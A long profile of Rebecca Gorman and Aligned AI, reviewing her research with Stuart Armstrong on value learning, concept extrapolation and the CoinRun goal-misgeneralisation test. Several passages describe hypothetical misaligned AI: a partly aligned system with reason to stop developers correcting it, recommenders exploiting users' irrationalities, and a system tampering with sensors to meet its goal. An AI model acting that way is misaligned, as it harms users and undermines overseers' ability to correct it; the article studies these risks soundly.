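# Rebecca Gorman: career and work as co-founder and chief executive of Aligned AI

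## Silicon Valley and the early career, to the late 2010s

Rebecca Gorman is a technologist and entrepreneur from Silicon Valley and the chief executive of Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, England, that develops methods for getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do what people intend. She founded it with Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who had spent about a decade at the University of Oxford studying the dangers of advanced AI. A September 2023 *Fortune* article about the pair, *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough* (Kahn, 2023), identified Gorman as chief executive. She held the same post in November 2025, when Aligned AI (2025) announced a podcast with "our CEO Rebecca Gorman" as host.

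Gorman explained Aligned AI's aim in 2023 on *The Dejargonizer*, a podcast on which Amir Mizroch, a former technology editor at *The Wall Street Journal*, makes founders describe their work without jargon. She said the company tries to help AI grasp concepts more as people do, so that people can tell a system what matters to them and the system can respect it.

### What AI alignment means

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what people actually want. It is hard partly because the developers of modern systems do not write out the rules a system follows. To build a program that tells camels from cows, they give it labelled photographs and let it find any pattern that separates the two. Gorman worked through this case on The Dejargonizer. If every camel in the photographs stands in a desert and every cow in a pasture, the program can get every answer right by checking for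 tan or green pixels, and its developers will see a perfect score. But it will then label a camel in a pasture "cow". More testing on similar photographs would not reveal the problem, because the wrong rule and the right rule give the same answers on them.

She gave two medical examples of the same fault. A skin-cancer detector learned to look for a ruler, because rulers often appeared in photographs of tumours but rarely in those of harmless moles. Another system, for spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays, worked in the laboratory but failed in the field. Many of its training images showed patients whom doctors had already treated with a chest drain, which is much easier to spot than a collapsed lung, but the patients who most need the diagnosis do not yet have a drain.

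Telling a system not to harm humans does little if its concept of a human, or of harm, is a stand-in like the tan pixel. Gorman described a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian who was crossing away from any crosswalk. The car's training data contained too few such pedestrians, she said, and the car failed to recognise this one. For the same reason, Aligned AI does not try to list the correct human values. In Gorman's view, systems built in the usual way cannot reliably follow any set of values, whoever chooses it.

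Other researchers worry more about a system that understands what people want but pursues something else. Gorman acknowledged that worry on the podcast but set it aside because, she said, the AI of 2023 did not yet know what people's interests were. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, addressed the version of the alignment problem that he considered to have the highest stakes and, as the title suggests, treated it as a question of motives. The two concerns overlap, since no system can aim to avoid harm without a workable idea of what harm is. But they lead to different research, and Gorman's company works on concepts rather than motives.

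### The Future of Humanity Institute and Stuart Armstrong

Armstrong came to the problem through the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years. It brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to study what its closing statement called "big-picture questions for human civilization", and it tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. Existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early or loses its long-term potential, was a core topic throughout.

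AI became a main subject of research at the institute only gradually. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its long-serving members, traces the change to a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. The institute held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011, and hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. It grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic. From 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, its home within the university, froze its fundraising and hiring. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg attributes the end to "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", though he warns readers that his history is not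 unbiased. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, ranks it among the quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world.

*Models of AI Safety*, a University of Saskatchewan announcement of a talk by Armstrong, lists an Oxford doctorate in mathematics in 2006, then a junior fellowship in Vienna, where he specialised in geometry. From 2008 he worked on computational biochemistry at the company InhibOx, and from 2011 he held research fellowships at the institute. He also wrote a short book on AI, *Smarter Than Us*. His 2012 paper with Sandberg and Bostrom was about how to control an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. His 2016 paper with Laurent Orseau, on "safely interruptible" agents, was about how people could stop a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption.

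The part of Stuart Armstrong's research most relevant to Gorman's career is his work on how to "map humanity's partially defined values" into an AI, as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes it. These values are only partially defined because people have never worked out what they imply in every situation a powerful system might meet. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), on its contributor page *Stuart Armstrong*, credits him with originating value extrapolation, a way to extend a value safely from the setting where a system learned it to a new one. In *Dr Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI*, an interview with EnSpire Oxford, the university's entrepreneurship service, he said he moved into business because his ideas had progressed far enough to put into practice and advances in AI made it urgent to do so.

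### Childhood, studies and an idea of entrepreneurship

Gorman came to the same problem from business. The fullest account of how she did so is her own, in the EnSpire Oxford interview *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*. She says she grew up in Silicon Valley and from an early age met and learned from technologists at major companies and at Xerox PARC, the Palo Alto laboratory whose engineers developed the laser printer, Ethernet and much of the graphical interface later used in personal computers. She learned to program at eight. She started small businesses throughout her childhood, and at fourteen she dreamed of reading about her "entrepreneurial triumphs" in *Forbes*. She does not say in the interview what the businesses sold or how they did.

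Gorman told EnSpire Oxford that Apple is the company that inspires her most, because it changed people's relationship with computers and expanded their sense of what they could do with them. If she had five minutes with Apple, she would ask how to persuade the world that new kinds of computing can amplify human potential instead of replacing it.

Gorman says that after school she studied business, marketing, sales and philosophy, "both academically and experientially", to prepare for her present role. That explanation is probably influenced by hindsight, since hardly anyone in the early 2000s could have planned to run an AI alignment company, and those subjects would suit someone who meant to run almost any company. Although she had programmed as a child, she did not choose computer science. She explained on The Dejargonizer that her friends who programmed had told her it was for people who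 did not program at home on projects of their own, "so it wasn't cool". She chose business instead. She also confirmed to Mizroch that she has a philosophy degree.

It is less clear where she studied. AI Speakers Agency's *Rebecca Gorman*, a page for event organisers, describes her as "educated at Oxford and Santa Clara University" but gives no degrees or dates. Santa Clara is in Silicon Valley, so she may have studied business there, but no profile connects the two. The profiles also don't state where she took the philosophy degree, or whether "educated at Oxford" refers to a degree, a shorter course or the research she later did there.

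In the EnSpire Oxford interview, Gorman defined entrepreneurship as joining up "what the world needs and what you uniquely can offer it". By her account, Aligned AI began with such a need, as AI had become steadily more dangerous over twenty years and someone had to find a way of making it safer that would also work as a business. She said a founder must be able to follow a genuine passion, communicate a vision and understand the field. She justified the first two partly by saying that investors look for them, and the third by saying that without it the passion never becomes a coherent and marketable plan. Armstrong, answering the same question, defined entrepreneurship as "being responsible for making your idea change the world in practice". He starts from the idea while she starts from the need and the market, a difference that roughly fits their training.

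### Testing the standard biography

Short profiles of Gorman tend to repeat three statements about the years before Aligned AI: that she built her first AI system 20 years ago, that she has advocated responsible AI since 2010, and that she is a serial entrepreneur. The AI Accelerator Institute, which organises industry events, has used the same paragraph about her on at least three event pages. London Futurists, a podcast that interviewed her, repeats two of the three statements in its episode notes. Most of the profiles are undated. The only one with an exact date is *Meet Rebecca Gorman*, by a *Fortune* correspondent, Lev-Ram (2023), published on 10 August 2023. The others mention an award or a company result from 2023, so they were written that year or later.

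| Source | Date | First AI system | Responsible AI since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lev-Ram | August 2023 | "20 years ago" | not mentioned |
| The Dejargonizer | 2023 | "over 20 years ago", at about 18 | not mentioned |
| EnSpire Oxford | 2023 or later | "20 years ago" | not mentioned |
| AI Speakers Agency | 2023 or later | "over 20 years ago" | not mentioned |
| AI Accelerator Institute | 2023 or later | "20 years ago" | stated |
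| London Futurists | 2023 or later | "20 years ago" | stated |

The six sources that agree here probably draw on a single biography that Gorman or the company supplied and that hosts and organisers adapted. The AI Accelerator Institute and London Futurists both write that Gorman "co-developed several advanced methods for AI alignment", and EnSpire Oxford uses nearly the same words about Armstrong. If the sources do share one biography, their agreement adds no evidence for its claims.

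Of the three, the first AI system has the best support. The date of Lev-Ram's piece puts it at about 2003, though Lev-Ram presents it as a "fun fact" and keeps "first A.I." in quotation marks. On The Dejargonizer, Gorman said it was "over 20 years ago" and, when Mizroch asked her age at the time, answered "I suppose 18". That gives 2003 or a little before, and would put her first programming, at eight, in the early 1990s at the latest. An undated page with the phrase "20 years ago" cannot establish the year, because a reader in 2026 would calculate 2006, which is too late.

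It is less clear what she built. She told Mizroch that business students at the time were learning to make AIs because a company could use them for predictions and for decisions about how to increase its value. She added that she would probably not have made one had she studied computer science. In her sketch of AI's history, researchers first taught computers to reason with symbols, then added statistics so that systems could learn from data, and later got far more out of the same techniques by adding data and computing power. A student's business predictor of about 2003 presumably belonged to the statistical stage and would have had little in common with what most readers now picture as an AI system. A capable student could well have built such a program, which makes the claim more believable, but it is also a weaker credential for alignment research than the profiles imply. Gorman did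 say that her interest in AI began at this practical level, with the limits that follow from how the technology works, which at least connects it to what Aligned AI does. There is no independent witness, and none of the profiles describes the data, the method or what became of the program.

The evidence that Gorman has advocated for responsible AI since 2010 is thinner. Neither source that gives the year cites a talk, article, campaign or organisation from that time, and Gorman does not mention 2010 in the EnSpire interview or on The Dejargonizer. Very few people were campaigning publicly for responsible AI in 2010. The Future of Humanity Institute, whose members had discussed the risks of AI for years, did not hold its first AI conference until January 2011. The closest corroboration is from Armstrong, who told EnSpire Oxford that Gorman had been working on the issue "for a long time" and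 was already preparing to launch a company when they joined forces. But he is her business partner, and "a long time" does not establish that she began by 2010. The claim may well be true of private conversations or work inside companies, but it remains unsupported as a claim about public advocacy.

"Serial entrepreneur" usually means someone who has founded several companies. The ventures Gorman's profiles mention are Aligned AI and the unnamed businesses of her childhood. AI Speakers Agency adds that over two decades she "has been involved with leading startups and incubators", which can mean either that she led them or that they were prominent, and it names none of them. The agency's profile of her co-founder, *Dr. Stuart Armstrong*, lists his past positions at InhibOx and IOpener, so the agency does not always omit earlier employers.

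Searches have not turned up the name of any company, job or publication of Gorman's from before 2019. The profiles describe the roughly fifteen years between her student project of about 2003 and the late 2010s only in general terms, mentioning startups, incubators, and what the agency calls research in "AI causality and ethics". Many people work that long in private companies and leave little trace online, so the lack of records does not show that the descriptions are false. Company registers or a dated CV could confirm or refute most of them. The next specific detail comes from Lev-Ram, who writes that Gorman was living in San Francisco when she met Armstrong.

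## Research with Stuart Armstrong, to early 2022

Gorman and Armstrong met at a talk he gave. She told Lev-Ram that the talk was about how an AI will misjudge what a person wants if it has only data about the person's behavior, a subject she called controversial and "dear to both our hearts". By her account, the meeting led to a long research collaboration and then to the company.

Lev-Ram does not date the talk. In 2018 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted a paper on the same problem by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, a former intern at the Future of Humanity Institute, so the talk may have taken place around then or soon after. Gorman and Armstrong must have met by September 2021, when a paper they co-wrote appeared.

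### From forum posts to a joint paper

Armstrong's acknowledgements record some of the early collaboration. He often tried out ideas on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. At the end of one post, *Knowledge manipulation and free will*, he thanked Gorman "for co-developing this idea". In the comments he linked to a paper from April 2020, so that exchange took place in 2020 or later. He has also credited Gorman with getting him interested in cybernetics, control theory and other older fields that study how one system regulates another.

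Their idea concerns Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 saw satellite warnings of five incoming missiles and chose not to report them. If someone had picked Petrov's breakfast because they knew it would tip his decision, Armstrong would call that manipulation, although the same breakfast served in ignorance would have been harmless. He concludes that an AI should know how its actions affect people's decisions but should not take that influence into account when choosing what to do. One reader objected that people hire therapists and fitness instructors to manipulate them into becoming better, and asked why an AI should not do the same. Armstrong replied that some people, himself included, value not being manipulated, and that manipulation also combines badly with AI systems that are trying to learn people's values. He wrote in the post that it would be foolish to constrain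 an AI by restricting its knowledge, but he and Gorman take a rather different view in their 2022 paper.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), by Sandberg, Armstrong, Gorman and England, is about forecasting rather than alignment. It deals with S-shaped curves, in which growth speeds up and then slows towards a ceiling. Forecasters fit such curves to epidemics, populations and the spread of new technologies. The four found that the curves often match past data impressively but predict the future poorly unless the data already run past the inflection point, where growth begins to slow. A commenter on Armstrong's announcement of Aligned AI cited the paper when naming Gorman as co-founder.

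Early growth contains little information about what will later slow it. The usual formula for growth that levels off is L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k the growth rate and t₀ the time of inflection. Long before t₀, the curve is almost exactly exponential, and doubling the ceiling while moving the inflection later by (ln 2)/k leaves the early part looking the same. Someone counting infections in the first weeks of an epidemic therefore cannot tell from the counts whether it will stop at one million cases or two. The 2022 paper starts from a similar difficulty, which is that the same behaviour fits several accounts of what a person wants.

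### Affiliation and funding

Lev-Ram writes that Gorman conducted research "at the University of Oxford", but her papers list other affiliations. *Sigmoids behaving badly* places her at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a Californian charity that supplies university research groups with staff and services for work on existential risk. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) lists her at the Initiative and at Aligned AI. It lists only Armstrong at the Future of Humanity Institute, and also places him at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. Gorman most likely worked with an Oxford researcher, and perhaps in Oxford, through the charity. Neither paper indicates that she held a university post.

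The European Research Council and MIRI funded the 2021 paper. The 2022 paper's acknowledgements credit MIRI again, as well as the Berkeley charity, the Leverhulme Trust and the Alexander Tamas programme on AI safety research. They also include thanks to several well-known figures in the field, including Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano and Shane Legg. This shows whom the pair had been talking to, but not whether any of them agreed with the result.

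Gorman is the first author of the 2022 paper, and the main ideas seem to have been hers. Armstrong (2022) announced it on the forum on 8 April, in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, as "building on her ideas". He was her business partner by then, but co-authors do not usually give away credit without reason. They submitted the paper to the engineering body IEEE for publication. Her page in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Rebecca Gormann* (her surname is misspelled), still listed it only as a preprint in April 2024. The page also lists two other 2022 papers, on manipulation and on how AI changes what people want, which she and Armstrong wrote with Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton.

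### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

In value learning, an AI infers people's values from data, because nobody can write those values down as a set of rules. The data might be what people say they want (their stated preferences) or what their choices imply (their revealed preferences). Gorman and Armstrong distrust both, because people often do not say what they really want, and their choices reveal it only if they choose rationally. Netflix moved from stated to revealed preferences. Its Netflix Prize, a contest to improve its recommendations, relied on customers' DVD ratings, but the company later found it more useful to track how much people watched and whether they remained customers.

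The 2022 paper separates a person's preferences (R), which are what the person actually values, from their irrationalities, the ways their choices fail to serve those preferences. It models the irrationalities as a flawed decision procedure (p). Together, R and p produce the human policy (π), which is how the person behaves in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann had earlier shown that nobody can recover R and p from π alone. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) described their work as extending ordinary value learning to cases where an AI has to learn a person's biases as well as their values.

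Suppose a man eats a packet of biscuits every night. He either wants the biscuits or wants to avoid them, and he either reliably does what he wants or reliably does the opposite. These four combinations produce only two behaviours, eating and not eating. If he eats, either he wants to and is doing what he wants, or he wants not to and is acting against his own wishes. Watching him for another year will not show which is true, because both explanations predict that he will keep eating.

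Gorman and Armstrong express this with entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty:

H(R, p) > H(π)

In the biscuit case, if all four combinations are equally likely, finding the right one takes two bits of information (two yes-or-no answers), and the man's behaviour supplies only one. The other has to come from elsewhere, for example from someone telling the AI that the man acts sensibly. The AI can then work out that he wants the biscuits. In the paper's terms, p and π together give R, except for preferences that could never affect a person's actions.

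Armstrong made the same argument in a short post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, and a reader objected that human behaviour contains a lot of information, perhaps enough. The reply was that all of it can always be explained by assuming that people are fully rational and always do what they want. That explanation is also simpler than any that includes biases, so telling an AI to prefer simple explanations would push it towards the wrong answer.

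The missing information has to come from what the 2022 paper calls normative assumptions. Some are so ordinary that nobody thinks to state them, such as that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others settle conflicts within a person, such as whether moral values outrank tastes, or extend preferences to new situations. Aligned AI took up this last problem as concept extrapolation. Programmers add some assumptions without noticing when they correct "obvious" errors in their data. A full list would be far too complex to write by hand. Armstrong suggested in his post that an AI which already understood human concepts might need only a pointer, such as an instruction to treat a body of psychology research as roughly true. When a reader asked whether that would yield the right assumptions, he answered that it would not, but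 that it would probably come closer than other approaches.

### Knowledge as power

An AI that maximises people's preferences must first know what they are. People's preferences, how rationally they pursue them and how they behave are connected, so an AI that learns about preferences also learns something about how people will behave, and therefore how to manipulate them. Gorman and Armstrong consider two situations where this matters.

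In one situation, developers are still working to align an AI. They try some normative assumptions, see what the AI does and adjust. Its goals are partly wrong until they finish, and if it becomes powerful before then, it may have reason to stop them from adding more assumptions. Armstrong and three colleagues had shown in 2020 that a system that learns its objective while pursuing it can have an incentive to manipulate the learning process. In the other situation, the AI never shares people's goals but has limited power, perhaps because it can only recommend videos. The more it knows about human policy, the better it can get around its limits.

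For both, the paper recommends that the AI know as much as possible about preferences and as little as possible about policy and irrationalities. For the limited AI, it ranks knowledge of preferences as the safest, followed by policy, with irrationalities the most dangerous. An AI that knows only what people value has to offer them something they value to achieve its goals, while one that knows only their weaknesses can only exploit those weaknesses.

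This is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's earlier remark about restricting an AI's knowledge. He was describing how an AI should behave if its designers could make it ignore its influence on people, whereas the 2022 paper is about systems that nobody has yet aligned.

### The video recommender

To illustrate the ranking, Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one video a day to a user and earns a point if the user watches it to the end. Each day it chooses from 1,000 randomly generated videos. A video has ten features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Five relate to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five to irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers and listicles. The user has a number for each feature, measuring taste for the first five and susceptibility for the other five.

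The chance that the user watches the video to the end is exp(−d_R² − d_p²), where d_R is the distance between the video and the user on the five preference features and d_p is the distance on the five irrationality features. A user who matches the video perfectly on all ten features is certain to finish it, and the chance falls as either distance grows.

Watching a video is worth 10 − 100 d_R² to the user, and any other use of that time is worth 0. The user therefore gains only if d_R² is below 0.1.

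Suppose the day's choice is between two videos. Video A suits the user's tastes but has few tricks that work on this person, so d_R² is 0.05 and d_p² is 0.5. The chance of a full viewing is exp(−0.55), or 58%, and watching is worth +5. Video B suits the user's tastes less but has well-chosen cliff-hangers, so d_R² is 0.2 and d_p² is 0.1. Its chance of a full viewing is exp(−0.3), or 74%, and watching is worth −10. A system that earns points for completed videos picks B.

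The paper compares four systems with that goal. One starts with no information about the user, one with the user's preferences, one with the user's irrationalities and one with both. A system that lacks some of this information learns by comparing what the user has finished or abandoned with the likely behaviour of a thousand imaginary users. A fifth system, the aligned one, ignores completion and always picks the video closest to the user's preferences. The results are averages over 150 users.

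| System | Videos watched to the end | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing at first | under 40% at the start, then rising | negative, between the next two at first |
| Knows preferences | between the first and the all-knowing system | negative, least bad at first, then falling |
| Knows irrationalities | same as the system that knows preferences | negative, worst at first, then improving |
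| Knows both | about 77% | about −2.4 |
| Aligned | about 46% | about +3 |

In another version, the system had what the paper calls grounded knowledge, the ability to connect its data to what the data are about. A person who sees where a viewer stopped watching might guess what put the viewer off, while the basic system records only that the video was unfinished. To imitate this understanding, Gorman and Armstrong gave the system one of the user's ten numbers, at random, after each rejected video. It began as badly as the system with no knowledge, but soon overtook the two with partial knowledge and approached the one with full knowledge. Since it could receive the same number twice, it would need about 29 rejections on average to collect all ten. Gorman and Armstrong worry that a real system might store data for years and then suddenly become able to interpret it, which would sharply increase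 its power over people. They cited their fuller paper on the subject, "Practical symbol grounding", as in preparation; dblp did not list it in April 2024.

### Is it worse for an AI to know irrationalities?

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that, however powerful an AI is, it is more dangerous for it to know people's irrationalities than their preferences. The simulation is weaker support for this than it looks, because the result depends on assuming that only preferences count towards the user's good. The viewing formula treats d_R and d_p the same way, so the system that knows only preferences and the one that knows only irrationalities get equally many videos watched. They differ only in what they do for the user. If cliff-hangers counted towards the user's good and storyline did not, the same simulation would show that knowing preferences was more dangerous.

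The authors state the assumption openly and defend it well, arguing that if an irrationality is by definition a way of failing to get what one values, then satisfying it adds nothing. But their result then depends mostly on that definition. They also assume that someone has already sorted the ten features into preferences and irrationalities. Some people enjoy cliff-hangers, and the first half of the paper explains why an AI could not tell them apart from people who are merely susceptible to cliff-hangers by watching their behaviour. Armstrong is more careful on this point in his forum summary, where he compares preferences "labelled as preferences" with biases "labelled as biases".

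In the simulation, a system's goal matters more than its knowledge of the user. Every system that aims at completed videos drifts towards −2.4 as it learns, including the one that started with knowledge of the user's preferences. That system treats its users less badly at first, but gets worse as it learns their weaknesses. Knowledge of preferences delays the harm, which could be valuable if developers use the time to correct the goal, but it does not make the system safe.

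An AI with the right goal could even use knowledge of a user's irrationalities to help them. A third video, C, with d_R² of 0.055 and d_p² of 0.3, would be worth +4.5, slightly less than A, but the user would have a 70% chance of finishing it. If an abandoned video counts as zero, C is worth about 3.2 on average and A about 2.9. A system designed to do what is best for the user, using knowledge of their weaknesses, would choose C, but the paper's aligned system would choose A because its choice is based only on preferences.

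The negative scores also depend on the number 10 in the reward formula, which sets how good a video must be to beat the user's other options. Raising that number to 14 would lift the all-knowing system from −2.4 to about +0.7 and the aligned one from +3 to about +4.8, again counting abandoned videos as zero. At around 27 the two would score the same, because users of the all-knowing system finish many more videos. So the finding that every engagement-driven system leaves its users worse off holds only where people have something fairly good to do instead.

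Gorman and Armstrong take their evidence from real users from a field experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who compared clicks with people's own ratings. Zhao and colleagues found "negative engagement", clicks that people made because they could not find what they were looking for. A system built to maximise clicks would encourage more of these. This is good evidence that people can engage more without being more satisfied, but clicking five times on a badly organised site is not irrational.

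A more recent argument supports the paper's ranking by removing the symmetry in its model. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), fast, emotional reactions are more frequent, more immediate and more similar across users than considered choices. They are therefore easier to predict, so a recommender trained on clicks and viewing time will learn them first. If so, real recommenders resemble the simulated system that starts with information about users' irrationalities, which did its users the most harm at the beginning.

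Gorman and Armstrong advise teaching an AI people's preferences directly instead of having it learn their biases and infer those preferences from their behaviour. A footnote adds that a company that serves only revealed preferences risks losing dissatisfied customers, damaging its reputation and facing legal action. But learning preferences directly still requires the normative assumptions that are too complex to write out, and the paper offers no method for supplying them.

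## Founding and leading Aligned AI, 2021 to 2023

Gorman and Armstrong set up their company a few months before they released the 2022 paper. It was incorporated on 13 December 2021, according to the British company register (Companies House, *ALIGNED AI LIMITED*). Armstrong announced the company publicly on 17 February 2022, and from 1 to 4 March the founders took questions on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

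In August 2023, Lev-Ram described Gorman in *Fortune* as "two years in", and in September Kahn, also in *Fortune*, called the company one year old. It was about 20 months old in August and 21 in September, so Lev-Ram probably rounded up and Kahn rounded down.

The EA Forum describes Aligned AI as a "benefit corporation". Many American states have a legal form of that name, for companies that pursue a public good alongside profit. British law has no such form, and Companies House lists Aligned AI as an ordinary private limited company. Any binding commitment to the public good would have to be in the company's articles of association.

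### Why a company and not a charity

One reader asked during the March session why the founders had chosen to run the company for profit. Gorman replied that when she and Armstrong were doing research together, she would sometimes ask him how alignment methods would get into the AI systems that people were building. He would answer that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar laboratories would build them in. "But what about everybody else?" she would ask. She wrote that Aligned AI was their answer to that question. She also hoped to recruit talented people who would otherwise take well-paid jobs elsewhere and give the money away.

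The reader also asked who would buy the product if governments did not regulate the problem it solved. Gorman compared the product to computer-aided design software, which engineers buy without being forced to because they want their bridges to stay up. Companies, she argued, likewise want to avoid paying for settlements and public relations when their AI goes wrong. Aligned AI would begin with research, which she likened to the principles of civil engineering, and build the results into its product.

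The comparison works well for failures that are expensive and easy to trace. But engineers also work under building codes, professional licences and legal liability, which is part of why they pay for good tools. The launch announcement had named companies that needed to meet rules on fairness and robustness as likely customers, and Gorman argued that there would be others.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

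The research behind the product starts from the way concepts break down. *Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer by Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), explains this with the concept of death. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. The definition was easy to check, and it worked because a stopped heart went together with everything else that mattered, such as the person never waking up and the brain decaying. Medical advances then meant that someone whose heart had stopped could be walking the next day. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

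Franklin and colleagues call this breakdown model splintering. They argue that it can happen to any concept outside mathematics, because such concepts refer to sets of features that usually occur together. An AI that relies on one of those features fails when the features no longer occur together, as in Gorman's camel example. If the concept defines the AI's goal, the goal also stops working as intended. A system told to reduce carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors, might tamper with the sensors.

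The remedy is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to a new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible, as doctors did when they moved from heart death to brain death. Armstrong's value extrapolation is the case where the concept is a value. The primer does not give a way to measure how much meaning an extension keeps. Armstrong acknowledged this difficulty in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview for a podcast on AI safety research. He said that some concepts have one obvious successor, but others have several. The old idea of temperature, for example, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how people feel heat. He knew of no theory showing that extrapolation had to succeed or had to fail, and thought that experiments would have to settle the question.

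He described one such experiment. Each picture in the training data shows two handwritten digits, one above the other. Two zeros have the label "zero" and two ones have the label "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could use any of hundreds of curves and strokes. New pictures without labels narrow the choice. If many of them show a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, the system can identify the top and bottom digits as separate features and form a rule for each, but it can't tell from these pictures which rule is right.

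Armstrong considered that last choice the easier part. An AI that has seen videos of happy people might conclude that its designers want more such videos, or that they want people to be happy. Once it has identified both possibilities, he said, most of the problem is solved, because it can pursue both or a person can tell it which to choose. The company therefore focused first on generating good candidates.

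### Objections to the launch

Readers of the February announcement were friendly but wanted more detail. One, who had followed Armstrong's work for years, downvoted the post because it declared the problem solvable without explaining what had changed. The founders answered that the problem was central to alignment, so progress on it would not be wasted, and that they had already produced some of the key concepts. They gave a reason to work on the problem but did not identify a new method.

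Another reader thought the idea sounded like coherent extrapolated volition, a much older proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had more self-control. The founders replied that Yudkowsky's method extrapolates the person and derives values from that idealised person. They said their own method extends concepts from one model of the world to another and could begin without any knowledge of human psychology. The digit experiment illustrates this real difference in method, since nothing in it depends on what people are like. Both proposals still share the difficulty that someone has to decide which extension counts as correct.

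The most searching exchange was about how anyone would know that the problem had been solved. The founders gave the example of NASA in 1968, which had not yet landed anyone on the Moon but had solutions for most parts of the task. They listed evidence that would give them similar confidence. The method should work wherever people could test it fully, for example if an AI successfully ran a school from a list of moral principles. It should also survive deliberate attempts to break it, and strong theoretical arguments should support its holding in extreme situations. The questioner objected that alignment researchers were already aiming for most of the list, and doubted that anyone could develop the theory. The founders agreed that the list was not very novel.

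### How agents learn the wrong goal in CoinRun

Aligned AI's best-known result came in September 2023 and involved the video game CoinRun. Researchers at OpenAI had created the game to test reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from rewards. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a character that starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right.

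Since the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent gets the same rewards whether it pursues the coin or the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still ran skilfully to the end and often missed the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting because that goal matched the right one during training.

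Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, the company's paper on its own test, define the failure with two reward functions. Let R be the intended reward, here for getting the coin, and R′ the substitute, for reaching the right-hand end. Write π for the agent's behaviour, and π(R) and π(R′) for the best behaviour under each reward. Then:

- in training, π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)
- in the new setting, π ≈ π(R′), but π differs from π(R)

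When two goals both fit the training data, learning systems tend to learn the simpler one, and running to the right is simpler than recognising a coin and going to it.

### What ACE does

ACE stands for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". (Kahn's article has "extraction", which is a mistake.) Gorman is the last of the paper's five authors. The method has several steps:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels and keeps a record of which situations earned a reward. Each record combines the last two images, which show how the character is moving, with a bar whose shade of grey represents the agent's action.
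2. It explores 50 levels in which the coin has moved, going mainly right and saving the first 50 time steps. It receives no rewards there.
3. ACE compares the new images with the old records and produces two candidate reward functions. In the test, one corresponded to reaching the end and the other to getting the coin.
4. The agent either pursues the average of the two, which the paper calls the "prudent" option, or shows a person a typical high-scoring image for each and lets the person choose.
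5. With the coin chosen, the agent trains for another 100,000 time steps on the new kind of level, using ACE's estimate as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues then ran the agents on 50,000 further levels. The baseline was a program that moved or jumped to the right at random.

| Agent | Coins collected | Points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Right-moving baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
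| Prudent ACE, no human choice | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

*Fortune*'s figures of 72% and 59% are therefore correct, but its description of them needs correcting. Kahn called the 59% the score of the previous best software, but it is the score of a standard agent that the company trained itself, following the 2021 study. The paper does not compare ACE with any rival method for solving the problem. Kahn's "random actions" baseline moved only to the right, which is why it collected more than half the coins.

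A larger omission is that a person chose the goal by picking between two pictures. Kahn wrote that ACE tests its hypotheses against the new data and repeats the process until it finds one that fits. The paper contains no such loop, and the new levels could not have settled the question, because they show that the coin and the end of the level can be in different places but not which of them the designers care about. As in the 2022 paper, that information had to come from outside the data. Aligned AI's press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, also left out the person's choice and stated that ACE works out to go for the coin "just as a human would".

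Without the choice, ACE still gained about 6.3 points over the standard agent, half of the full improvement. This may be the more impressive number, but it depends on the two goals being compatible, since an agent can pick up a coin and then keep going right. Armstrong acknowledged on AXRP that averaging works badly when the candidates are directly opposed. He also called asking a human a "practical stopgap" that would ultimately not work for more advanced systems.

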